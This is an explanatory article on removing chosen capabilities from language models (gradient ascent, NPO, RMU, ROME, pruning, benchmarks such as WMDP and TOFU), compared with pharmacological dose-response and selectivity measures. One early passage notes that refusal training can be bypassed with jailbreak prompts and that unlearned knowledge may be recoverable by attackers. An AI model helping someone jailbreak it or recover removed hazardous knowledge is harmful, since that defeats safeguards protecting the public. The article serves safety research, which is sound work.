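# Selectivity ratios and dose-response curves for targeted capability removal

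## What is targeted capability removal, and how is it done?

Targeted capability removal means changing a trained AI model so that it loses one chosen ability or body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Most of the research concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. These networks store what they learn in their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nothing marks which weights support which fact or skill, and many skills depend on the same weights, so a change that damages one ability usually damages others too. This unintended loss is called collateral damage.

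Pharmacologists have a similar problem, because a drug's wanted and unwanted effects both grow with the dose. They report the tradeoff with dose-response curves and selectivity ratios. People who remove capabilities from models have no such convention. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), who introduced *OpenUnlearning*, a software library of competing methods and tests, report that each benchmark has its own evaluations and that researchers do not agree on which are best.

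Much of this work is called machine unlearning. Strictly, the term means making a model end up as if it had never trained on certain data. Retraining from scratch without those data would achieve this, but it is too expensive for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper procedures that come close. The term now also covers requests that do not point to particular training data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that a fact or capability may come from records that nobody can identify.

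### Why remove a capability, when a model can refuse?

In AI safety, the main motive is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as information about pathogens or software vulnerabilities, which is useful to attackers as well as to researchers and defenders. Privacy law is another motive. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to delete their personal data, and deleting the database entry is not enough if a model has memorized the data. Copyright holders have similar complaints, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Developers may also want to remove facts that are wrong or out of date, as Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) mention in *Dissecting Language Models*.

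Some of these jobs are harder than others. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most promising application, because the request is to remove specific pieces of data. They are more doubtful about hazardous capabilities, since a model may be able to reconstruct a dangerous procedure from harmless knowledge it still has.

Developers today usually guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, so a user can still obtain it with a prompt that gets around the training (a jailbreak). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that removing the knowledge is safer, because a jailbroken model cannot supply knowledge it lacks.

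A model that withholds an answer and a model that has lost the knowledge can both fail the same test. To tell them apart, Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answers from the internal state of their altered models. It did only slightly better than guessing, which is decent evidence that the models weren't merely refusing to answer. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may obscure the knowledge more than erase it. Separate tests are needed to find out whether an attacker can recover it.

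### Forget sets, retain sets and neighbors

Most methods start from two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. These sets are inputs to the procedure and are distinct from the capabilities themselves. The target is the capability or body of knowledge that the developer wants to remove. A neighbor is a capability close to the target that should survive, and a distant control is an unrelated capability used to detect general damage to the model.

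The experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity from a model. Their biosecurity forget set consisted of research papers and included none of the exam questions they later used to test the model. They had collected harmless texts on biology and computing for the retain set, but their method worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because closely related texts tended to teach the model what they were trying to remove. The altered model kept its scores in college biology and college computer science. Its scores fell steeply in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed knowledge, which the retain set had not singled out for protection.

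### The main methods

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts a text. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the usual loss is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. Gradient descent computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats. Below, $L_F$ is the average loss on the forget set and $L_R$ is the average loss on the retain set.

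Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, raising the loss $L_F$ instead of lowering it. More steps or a higher learning rate make the intervention stronger. Because the loss has no upper limit, the procedure has no built-in stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) found that the model's performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

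Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight. It minimizes

$$-\gamma L_F + \alpha L_R .$$

Raising $\gamma$ relative to $\alpha$ strengthens the removal, as does running for longer.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the collapse differently. Let $r$ be the probability that the changed model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Zhang and colleagues minimize the average over the forget set of

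$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right).$$

The gradient of this expression is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. That factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely, so examples the model has already unlearned contribute less to the update. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the factor shrinks. When an answer has become a hundred times less likely, the factor is about 0.02 with $\beta = 1$ and about 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the removal stronger, as do more steps or a higher learning rate. Researchers often add the retain-set loss to NPO as well.

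RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method Li and colleagues introduced. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network computes as it reads a text. Write $h_\theta$ for the activations of the changed model at one chosen layer and $h_0$ for those of the original. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert^2 ,$$

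where $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout and the two averages run over the words of the forget and retain sets. On hazardous text the first term pushes the activations toward a large, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot process properly. The second term holds the activations on harmless text where they were. A larger $c$ pushes further, and a smaller $\alpha$ weakens the restraint.

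Locate-and-edit methods aim at single facts. To find where a model stores one, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, scrambled the name of the subject in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the internal states one at a time to see which brought back the answer, Seattle. Certain middle layers mattered most. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table, in which a vector $k$ representing the subject retrieves a vector $v$ representing what the model has stored about it. It then replaces the matrix with

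$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top},$$

where $C$ summarizes the other keys in the table and $\Lambda$ is just large enough that $\hat{W}k$ equals a new $v$, one that leads to the answer "Paris". This is the smallest disturbance to the other entries that still writes the new fact. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers so that it can edit many facts at once, as *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) explains. ROME has no obvious strength setting. The nearest equivalents are the size of the update, which an experimenter could scale up or down, and the number of facts edited.

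Pruning switches off parts of the network. Pochinkov and Schoots measured how active each neuron was on the forget set and divided that by its activity on the retain set. At each step, they set the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios to zero, then recomputed the ratios because other parts of a network can take over from the missing ones. The strength of pruning is the share of neurons removed.

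Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. The vector is multiplied by a number called the strength, and setting the strength to zero restores the original model.

All seven methods thus have a setting that an experimenter can increase, but the settings are in different units, and there is no natural way to convert steps of gradient ascent into a percentage of neurons.

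### What the benchmarks count as success

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but left out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Researchers pair WMDP with MMLU, a general exam in the same format that spans dozens of academic subjects. Removal succeeds if the WMDP score drops to near 25% and the MMLU score stays close to the original. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to the open model Zephyr-7B, its biosecurity score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The MMLU score is an average over all subjects, so it could stay almost level even though the virology score fell.

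*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors invented by GPT-4. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. This avoids a problem that WMDP cannot, since nobody knows exactly what a commercial model has read. Three further sets of questions cover subjects increasingly distant from the target: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. A composite score called model utility covers all three.

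Because the data are invented, training a reference model on the remaining authors alone also takes little compute, and TOFU defines successful forgetting as resemblance to that model. For every forget-set question, TOFU computes the ratio between the probability of several wrong answers and that of a reworded correct one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in the unlearned and reference models, and its p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test found no significant difference between the two models, with 0.05 as the usual threshold.

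*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, with BBC news articles for one task and the Harry Potter novels for another. The retain set for the Harry Potter task is a fan encyclopedia about the books. *MUSE* lists six requirements. The model should not reproduce the removed text, answer questions about it, or show traces of having trained on it. It should keep its performance on the retain set, and the method should cope with large removals and with repeated ones. The standard is again a model trained without the forget set. On the news task, that reference model scored 33.1 on questions about the removed articles, because some answers are guessable, while the original model scored 63.9. Gradient ascent lowered this score to 0, but it also lowered the score on the retained articles from 55.2 to 0.

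The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks are both still in use. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports results on TOFU, and *GROM* (2026) reports results on MUSE.

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). Each record specifies a true fact and a false one to replace it. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates the scoring with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model assigns "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", and the paraphrase score repeats the check with different wording. The neighborhood score checks that "Paris" remains the more probable answer for similar subjects, such as the Louvre. A successful edit does well on all three.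 CounterFact tests replacement rather than removal, but it is unusual in including similar subjects to check for every edited fact.

### Two methods that the usual numbers cannot rank

Suppose two teams use different methods to remove the same target capability from the same model, then test the same neighboring capability. Method A cuts the target's score by 30 points and the neighbor's by 3. Method B cuts the target's score by 20 points and the neighbor's by 1. Method B appears more selective, since it removes 20 points from the target for each point the neighbor loses, while method A removes 10.

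But each team ran its method at only one strength, and method A removed more. If A were turned down until it also took 20 points off the target, the neighbor would lose fewer points too, but readers can't tell from the published figures how many fewer.

| Invented case | Target loses | Neighbor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Method B, as published | 20 | 1 |
| Method A, as published | 30 | 3 |
| Method A turned down, if most of the damage came late | 20 | 0.5 |
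| Method A turned down, if the damage built up evenly | 20 | 2 |

A is the more selective method at 20 points if most of its damage came late, but B is more selective if A's damage built up evenly. The published results fit both possibilities equally well. Telling them apart would require another run, with A at a weaker setting or B at a stronger one.

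## How do pharmacologists measure potency and selectivity?

Pharmacologists avoid this kind of ambiguity by testing a drug at a series of doses, from too low to have any effect to more than enough for the full effect, and drawing a curve through the results. Most measures of potency and selectivity are points on these curves or ratios between points on two curves.

### The dose-response curve

Researchers usually fit their measurements with the Hill equation, which has four adjustable numbers:

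$$E(d) = E_0 + (E_{\max} - E_0)\,\frac{d^{\,h}}{EC_{50}^{\,h} + d^{\,h}} .$$

Here $d$ is the dose and $E(d)$ is the effect. The baseline $E_0$ is the reading without any drug, and the maximum effect $E_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches as the dose rises. The EC50, or half-maximal effective concentration, is the dose at which the effect is halfway between the baseline and the maximum. The slope $h$ determines how abruptly the effect changes around that dose.

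The table shows two hypothetical drugs that differ only in slope. Both have a baseline of 10, a maximum of 90 and an EC50 of 10 nanomolar (nM, a unit of concentration).

| Dose (nM) | Effect, slope 1 | Effect, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 82 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 89.2 |
| 1,000 | 89.2 | 90.0 |

Raising the effect from 10% to 90% of its range takes an 81-fold increase in dose when the slope is 1 and a ninefold increase when the slope is 2. Because the useful doses span such a wide range, researchers space them by a constant factor and plot them on a logarithmic axis, which gives the curve its S shape.

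For drugs that reduce something, such as an enzyme's activity, pharmacologists often report the IC50, the concentration at which activity falls to half its level without the drug. The IC50 equals the EC50 only if the drug can reduce the activity to zero. If a drug with a slope of 1 can lower an enzyme's activity from 100 to 40 but no further, its EC50 is the concentration that lowers activity to 70. Its IC50, the concentration that lowers activity to 50, is five times as high. A drug that never brings the activity below 50 has an EC50 but no IC50.

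### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists use the EC50 to measure potency, which is how little of a drug it takes to produce an effect, and the maximum effect to measure efficacy, which is how large the effect can become. A drug can be high in one and low in the other. Harris, Frick and colleagues (2016), in *An unbiased metric of antiproliferative drug effect in vitro*, treated breast cancer cells with rotenone and phenformin, two drugs that interfere with metabolism. Phenformin was far less potent, with an EC50 of about 25,000 nM, roughly 3,000 times rotenone's EC50 of about 8.5 nM. But phenformin was more effective, because at very high doses the cell population shrank, while cells on rotenone kept multiplying at about a tenth of their normal rate.

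A selectivity measure calculated from two EC50s compares only potencies, so it would have the same value whether the unwanted effect eventually became severe or leveled off while still mild.

### From single readings to groups of subjects

The curves so far are graded, meaning they show the size of an effect in a tissue, cell culture or enzyme sample. A quantal curve shows the share of a group that responds at each dose, when each member either responds or does not. In *Pharmacological Evaluation of 3-Carbomethoxy Fentanyl in Mice*, researchers gave mice fentanyl and two related compounds and recorded only whether each animal showed the expected effect. They converted the percentages to probits, a scale based on the normal distribution that turns an S-shaped curve into a nearly straight line, and plotted these against the logarithm of the dose.

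The median effective dose, or ED50, is the dose at which half the subjects show the wanted effect. The TD50 is the corresponding dose for a toxic effect, and the LD50 is the dose that kills half. The slope of a quantal curve reflects how much the subjects differ from one another. When the curve is shallow, the most sensitive subjects respond to a small fraction of the dose that the least sensitive ones need.

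The therapeutic index compares the two medians:

$$\text{therapeutic index} = \frac{TD_{50}}{ED_{50}} .$$

A higher therapeutic index is better. Digoxin, a heart drug, has an index of about 2, and the sedative diazepam has one of about 100. Researchers also use the same ratio for unwanted effects other than poisoning, and for graded curves as well as quantal ones. *The Novel Positive Allosteric Modulator of the GABAB Receptor, KK-92A* reports an index of 8.64 for a compound that made rats work less for alcohol, where the unwanted effect was reduced movement. An index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two effects it compares.

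### Why two drugs with the same index can differ in safety

The therapeutic index uses only the midpoints of the two curves, but a doctor wants nearly every patient to benefit and almost none to be harmed. A stricter margin compares the dose that is toxic to 1% of subjects with the dose that works for 99%:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{TD_{1}}{ED_{99}} .$$

If the ratio $TD_1/ED_{99}$ is above 1, some dose works for at least 99% of subjects and harms at most 1%. The older version of the ratio uses the lethal dose for 1% of subjects in place of $TD_1$.

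Two hypothetical drugs each have an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg. Their quantal curves for effect and toxicity follow the Hill equation and run from 0% to 100%, with a slope of 6 for the first drug and 2 for the second.

| | Steep drug (slope 6) | Shallow drug (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic index | 10 | 10 |
| Dose that works for 99% | 21.5 mg | 99.5 mg |
| Dose that is toxic to 1% | 46.5 mg | 10.1 mg |
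| $TD_1/ED_{99}$ | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Share harmed at the dose that works for 99% | 0.01% | 50% |

A doctor could give everyone about 30 mg of the steep drug with little worry. With the shallow drug, a dose that works for nearly everyone harms half of them. Writing $h_E$ and $h_T$ for the slopes of the wanted and toxic effects, the margin is

$$\frac{TD_{1}}{ED_{99}} = \frac{TD_{50}}{ED_{50}} \times 99^{-(1/h_E + 1/h_T)} .$$

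With an index of 10 and equal slopes, the margin reaches 1 only when the slopes are about 4.

The stricter margin is also much harder to measure. *Development of Novel Alaninamide Derivatives with Anticonvulsant Activity and Favorable Safety Profiles* reports ED50 and TD50 values that were each estimated from three or four groups of six mice. One mouse is 17% of a group of six, so these groups are too small to show a 1% response. Estimating a $TD_1$ from such data would mean extending the fitted curve well beyond the measurements, and the result would depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

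### The IC50 ratio between two proteins

Long before a drug reaches animals or patients, chemists want to know whether it distinguishes between similar proteins. Anti-inflammatory drugs are a standard case. They relieve pain by blocking the enzyme COX-2, and many of them also block its relative COX-1, which helps protect the stomach lining. The usual measure is a ratio of two graded curves:

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{IC_{50}(\text{COX-1})}{IC_{50}(\text{COX-2})} .$$

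Above 1, the drug blocks COX-2 at lower concentrations than COX-1.

Laboratories report different selectivity ratios for the same drug. Celecoxib, a common reference drug in these experiments, had a ratio of about 28 in *Effects of lawsone and lawsone methyl ether on cyclooxygenase activity*, 56 in *Anti-nociceptive and Anti-inflammatory Activities of Asparacosin A* and 327 in *Towards safer anti-inflammatory therapy*. Most of the disagreement comes from the COX-2 measurement, which varied about thirteenfold, from 0.045 to 0.59 µM, while the COX-1 measurement varied about threefold, from 5.6 to 16.4 µM. A new compound with a ratio of 100 would look more selective than celecoxib in two of these experiments and much less selective in the third, which is why chemists test a reference drug alongside their own compounds.

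Selectivity also depends on the slopes of the dose-response curves. *Pharmacology, safety, efficacy and clinical uses of the COX‐2 inhibitor robenacoxib*, a review of a veterinary painkiller, notes that most drugs of this kind block about 80% of COX-2 at effective doses, and advises keeping COX-1 inhibition below 20%. Because the curves are often shallow, a drug with a high IC50 ratio can still exceed that limit at an effective dose. The review therefore also considers a stricter ratio, the concentration that blocks 20% of COX-1 divided by the one that blocks 80% of COX-2.

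If both dose-response curves have a slope of 1, blocking 80% of an enzyme's activity takes four times the IC50, and blocking 20% takes a quarter of it. The stricter ratio (the IC20 for COX-1 divided by the IC80 for COX-2) is therefore one sixteenth of the ordinary ratio of IC50s. A drug with an ordinary ratio of 56 has a stricter ratio of 3.5, and a dose that blocks 80% of COX-2 blocks about 7% of COX-1. If both slopes were 0.5, the stricter ratio would drop to 0.2, and a dose that blocks 80% of COX-2 would block about 35% of COX-1.

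A drug's concentration in patients also matters. Mills, Hug and colleagues (2026), in *Polypharmacology is an enduring and nearly universal property of kinase inhibitors*, examined the lung cancer drug alectinib. Its IC50 was 0.64 nM for its intended target, ALK, and 33 nM for PHKG2, a liver enzyme, a ratio of about 52. But alectinib peaks at about 1,380 nM in patients' blood, far above both values. Mills and colleagues suspect that this is why the drug often harms the liver, but that is still a guess, partly because much of a drug in the blood can be bound to proteins and unable to act on an enzyme.

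### Scoring a drug against a whole panel

Alectinib and many other modern cancer drugs are kinase inhibitors. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and humans have more than 500 of them. Most inhibitors bind in a pocket that is similar across the family, so a drug aimed at one kinase tends to bind several others. Companies now sell tests of a drug against hundreds of kinases, and researchers have devised several ways to reduce the results to one number.

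The raw data are usually dissociation constants. A drug's dissociation constant for a protein, $K_d$, is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of that protein's binding sites, so a lower value means tighter binding. For example, a hypothetical inhibitor tested on ten kinases might bind kinase A with a $K_d$ of 1 nM, kinase B with 10 nM, and the other eight weakly, with 10,000 nM each.

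The selectivity score is the simplest measure. It is the share of the panel that the drug binds more tightly than some threshold $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{\text{number of kinases with } K_d < x}{\text{number of kinases tested}} .$$

With a threshold of 3 µM, the invented inhibitor hits A and B and scores $2/10 = 0.2$. With a threshold of 5 nM it scores 0.1, and with 20 µM it scores 1. A lower score means higher selectivity. The score also counts every hit equally, so an inhibitor that binds two kinases at 1 nM gets the same S(3 µM) as one that binds the first at 1 nM and the second a thousand times more weakly.

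The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures how unequally a population shares its income. Here, inhibition takes the place of income. The chemist tests the drug on every kinase at one concentration, then sorts the percentages from smallest to largest, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and computes

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n} .$$

Zero means that the drug inhibits all kinases equally, and values near 1 mean that almost all the inhibition falls on a few. At a concentration $c$, simple binding gives an inhibition of $100\,c/(c+K_d)$ percent. At 1 µM the invented drug therefore inhibits A by 99.9%, B by 99.0% and each of the others by 9.1%. The percentages add up to 271.6 and the weighted sum $\sum i\,x_i$ is 2,217, so

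$$G = \frac{2 \times 2217}{10 \times 271.6} - 1.1 \approx 0.53 .$$

The same drug has a Gini coefficient of 0.82 when tested at 10 nM and 0.13 at 10 µM, so the coefficient can't be interpreted without the test concentration.

Uitdehaag and Zaman (2011), in *A theoretical entropy score as a single value to express inhibitor selectivity*, proposed a measure that needs neither a threshold nor a test concentration. Imagine all the kinases mixed together in equal amounts, with so little drug that every molecule finds a binding site and no site fills up. The molecules spread out in proportion to how tightly each kinase binds them. With $K_{a,i} = 1/K_{d,i}$, the share on kinase $i$ is

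$$p_i = \frac{K_{a,i}}{\sum_j K_{a,j}}, \qquad \text{and the selectivity entropy is} \qquad S_{\text{sel}} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

If the drug binds only one kinase, the entropy is 0. If it binds two equally well, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. For kinases A and B alone, with values of 1 and 10 nM, the shares are $10/11$ and $1/11$, and

$$S_{\text{sel}} = -(0.909 \ln 0.909 + 0.091 \ln 0.091) \approx 0.30 .$$

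The eight weak kinases add less than 0.01. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of equally bound targets, here about 1.4.

The partition index uses the same imaginary mixture but reports only the share of molecules on one reference kinase:

$$P_{\text{ref}} = \frac{K_{a,\text{ref}}}{\sum_j K_{a,j}} .$$

Researchers write the index as $P_{\max}$ when the reference is the kinase that the drug binds most tightly. For the invented inhibitor, $P_{\max}$ is about 0.91, where 1 would be perfect selectivity. The index depends only on that kinase's share, so it does not measure how the rest is distributed. Uitdehaag and Zaman compare a drug that binds two kinases at 1 nM with one that binds one kinase at 1 nM and ten more at 10 nM. Both have a $P_{\max}$ of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.84.

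### What else changes the numbers

All four scores depend on which proteins are in the panel. In a dataset of 38 inhibitors and 290 kinases, Uitdehaag and Zaman found that PI-103 had the lowest entropy, at 0.05. PI-103 inhibits both mTOR and PI3-kinase, but it looked this selective because PI3-kinase was not in the panel.

Panel size affects some measures of selectivity but not others. Suppose a drug binds two kinases equally well and nothing else. Its selectivity score is 0.2 on a panel of ten and 0.02 on a panel of a hundred, while its entropy is 0.69 on both. Neither measure is entirely satisfactory. Sparing 98 kinases is more impressive than sparing eight, but a drug tested on only ten might well bind some of the other ninety.

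Researchers disagree about whether the Gini coefficient depends on the number of kinases tested. Drewry, Wells and colleagues (2017), in *Progress towards a public chemogenomic set for protein kinases*, write that its values are directly comparable across panels of different sizes. Bosc, Meyer and Bonnet (2017), in *The use of novel selectivity metrics in kinase research*, call it particularly sensitive to panel size. The formula supports Bosc and colleagues, at least for small panels, because a drug that inhibits exactly one of $n$ kinases gets the highest possible score, $(n-1)/n$. This maximum is 0.67 for three kinases and 0.90 for ten, but it is so close to 1 for several hundred that the limit hardly matters.

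Low activity can also distort a score. Under a strict threshold, a drug that binds nothing tightly has a selectivity score of zero, which looks like perfect selectivity. The Gini coefficient can instead make inactive compounds look unselective. In *Structure–Activity Relationships and Target Selectivity of Phenylsulfonylamino-Benzanilide Inhibitors Based on S1647*, compounds that were inactive against all three proteins tested scored close to 0, as did compounds that inhibited all three.

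Test conditions are another source of trouble, especially for IC50s. Most kinase inhibitors compete for their binding site with ATP, the molecule from which kinases take phosphate groups. The more ATP there is, the more drug it takes to get the same inhibition:

$$IC_{50} = K_d\left(1 + \frac{[\text{ATP}]}{K_m}\right),$$

where $K_m$ is the ATP concentration at which the kinase works at half its top speed. Laboratories usually test each kinase at its own $K_m$, which makes every IC50 twice the $K_d$. Living cells contain about 5,000 µM of ATP whatever the kinase. Take two kinases that both bind a drug with a $K_d$ of 10 nM, one with a $K_m$ of 50 µM and one with 500 µM. In the laboratory test both IC50s are 20 nM and the drug shows no preference. At the ATP level of a cell the IC50s are 1,010 and 110 nM, and the drug prefers the second kinase about ninefold.

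When the measurement is taken can matter just as much. Cancer researchers often count living cells 72 hours after adding a drug. Suppose untreated cells double every day and a dose halves their growth rate. The treated culture has 71% as many cells as the untreated one after one day, 50% after two days and 35% after three. The drug slows growth by the same amount throughout, but the dose is below the IC50 on day one, equal to it on day two and above it on day three.

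Harris and colleagues proposed measuring the growth rate after the drug has had time to take full effect. For two drugs tested on one line of breast cancer cells, the EC50s based on growth rate were more than five times higher than those based on the usual count. In one melanoma cell line, the IC50s from the two methods differed nearly 100-fold. The cell population had briefly declined and then recovered, so the usual count made this line look much more sensitive than three similar ones. The four lines differed little in sensitivity when measured by growth rate.

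Even with better measurements, a drug that binds only the wrong kinase would still get an excellent selectivity score, as would a model that lost only the wrong capability. Wang, Pulkkinen and Aittokallio (2022), in *Target-specific compound selectivity for multi-target drug discovery and repurposing*, therefore scored each drug against a named target. On a logarithmic scale, they subtracted the drug's average potency at all other kinases from its potency at the target. They repeated this with only the five kinases at which the drug's potency was closest to its potency at the target, then averaged the two results.

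Two inhibitors of the kinase PLK1 show why the second comparison is useful. GSK-461364A binds PLK1 about 250 times more tightly than its next-best target. BI-2536 also binds PLK1 most tightly, but only about four times more tightly than the related kinase PLK2. An average over hundreds of mostly unaffected kinases would largely hide that difference.

### Did the field settle on one measure?

A selective drug should have a low selectivity score, low entropy, a high Gini coefficient and a high $P_{\max}$, but these measures often give conflicting results for the same drug. These are values Uitdehaag and Zaman list for six of their 38 inhibitors.

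| Inhibitor | S(3 µM) | Gini | $P_{\max}$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-103 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Gefitinib | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SB-431542 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 1.56 |
| Sunitinib | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 2.05 |
| Staurosporine | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 2.91 |
| Dasatinib | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 3.21 |

The Gini coefficient rates dasatinib, which binds 28% of the panel, as more selective than gefitinib, which binds 7%. Converting dissociation constants into percentages seems to cause this. When Uitdehaag and Zaman computed the coefficient from association constants instead, its ranking came much closer to those of entropy and $P_{\max}$, but all 38 scores then fell between 0.87 and 0.99. $P_{\max}$ oddly puts SB-431542 almost level with sunitinib, although SB-431542 binds five kinases below 3 µM and sunitinib binds 181. SB-431542 binds four of its five kinases about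 equally well, which is enough to lower its $P_{\max}$.

A good measure should also give similar results in different laboratories. Uitdehaag and Zaman had a second company test 16 of the inhibitors with a different technique. The entropy and S(3 µM) were the most consistent across the two sets of results. $P_{\max}$ was less consistent, because any error in its one reference value affects the whole index. Uitdehaag and Zaman concluded that the entropy, which they had proposed, was the best general measure.

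Bosc and colleagues compared the four measures with two new ones, trying several thresholds for any measure that needed one. The first new measure, the window score, is the share of the panel whose binding strength lies within a chosen distance of the strongest. The second, the ranking score, is the gap between the strongest value and a lower-ranked one, such as the tenth strongest. In a dataset of 72 inhibitors and about 440 kinases, most of the measures identified broadly the same inhibitors as selective, but the Gini coefficient had almost no correlation with the rest. Wang and colleagues later found the same exception, but they used the same dataset, so their result is not independent confirmation.

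Nineteen of the inhibitors also appeared in a second dataset, for which another laboratory had measured just the percentage of inhibition at 0.5 µM. The correlation between the two datasets was only 0.13 for entropy, 0.25 for $P_{\max}$ and −0.15 for the Gini coefficient. The selectivity score had correlations of about 0.9 at matched thresholds.

The earlier finding that entropy is robust came from a different kind of data, which may explain why this result seems to contradict it. Bosc and colleagues had to estimate each IC50 from a single inhibition percentage, and they suspect that this conversion is the cause. That is plausible because, at 0.5 µM, a kinase with a $K_d$ of 1 nM shows 99.8% inhibition and one with 10 nM shows 98.0%. Ordinary measurement error can easily hide a gap of less than two percentage points, even though it reflects a tenfold difference in binding. Entropy and $P_{\max}$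 depend mostly on the tightest binders, where a single high dose is least informative. Counting the kinases above 50% inhibition is much less sensitive to such errors.

Bosc and colleagues concluded that no selectivity measure was yet definitively better than the others, and recommended using several that do not correlate with each other. Drewry and colleagues also used several measures to choose compounds for a public collection of kinase inhibitors. In one batch, a potent compound qualified if its Gini coefficient was above 0.75, its entropy was below 1.65, or it inhibited less than 2% of the panel by more than 90%. A compound that met only the Gini criterion also had to inhibit no more than seven kinases by more than 90%. For a second batch, which another company tested on a larger panel, the limit was 4% of the panel inhibited by more than 65%.

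Researchers still choose their own selectivity measures. Mills and colleagues tested 192 inhibitors on 468 kinases, including some mutants, and used the partition index because it is easy to understand. They added a different measure to decide which compounds were selective enough to serve as research tools. In *CUE*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict each of four selectivity measures from a drug's chemical structure: the partition index, the entropy, the window score and the ranking score. They checked only the ranking score predictions against a second dataset, because the other three measures had substantially different distributions there, which they attributed to the different panels.

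## What do the scores now in use leave out?

Researchers who remove capabilities from models also use several competing scores. Most combine how much of the target capability a model has lost with how much of its other capabilities it has kept. The scores differ in how they combine the two, which other capabilities they include, and whether they cover one setting of the removal method or many.

### Scores for edited facts

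CounterFact's efficacy and paraphrase scores count how often an edited model finds the new answer more probable than the old one, and its neighborhood score counts how often the old answer stays ahead for similar subjects. Meng and colleagues also combined the three in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{efficacy} + 1/\text{paraphrase} + 1/\text{neighborhood}} .$$

A harmonic mean is closer to the lowest value than an ordinary average is. For scores of 100, 95 and 40, the average is 78 and the harmonic mean is 66.

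The neighborhood score depends on which similar subjects the test includes. It also doesn't measure how far the probabilities move. Suppose a model is asked where the Louvre is and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Rome" 0.01. After an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, these become 0.30 and 0.20. The probability of the correct answer has fallen by two-thirds, but the neighborhood score stays the same.

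### Weighted sums and products

For the removal of a whole subject, a common approach is to average percentage changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tested whether a language model could write forget sets as good as those that experts assemble. They scored each result with

$$\mathcal{U} = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r ,$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the target and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general benchmarks (MMLU, school mathematics and trivia).

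Two of Zhu and colleagues' cybersecurity results show how the utility score can hide damage to a closely related subject. They applied a method called ELM to the same Mistral model with two forget sets, one synthetic and one from experts. Both lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 41.5% to 26.5%. The synthetic set got the higher utility, 14.7 against 13.9, because it did less damage to the general benchmarks. But the model's score in computer security, the closest MMLU subject, fell from 66% to 27% with the synthetic set and only to 43% with the expert one. Zhu and colleagues list these scores in a separate column, but the utility formula counts computer security only as one of MMLU's 57 subjects.

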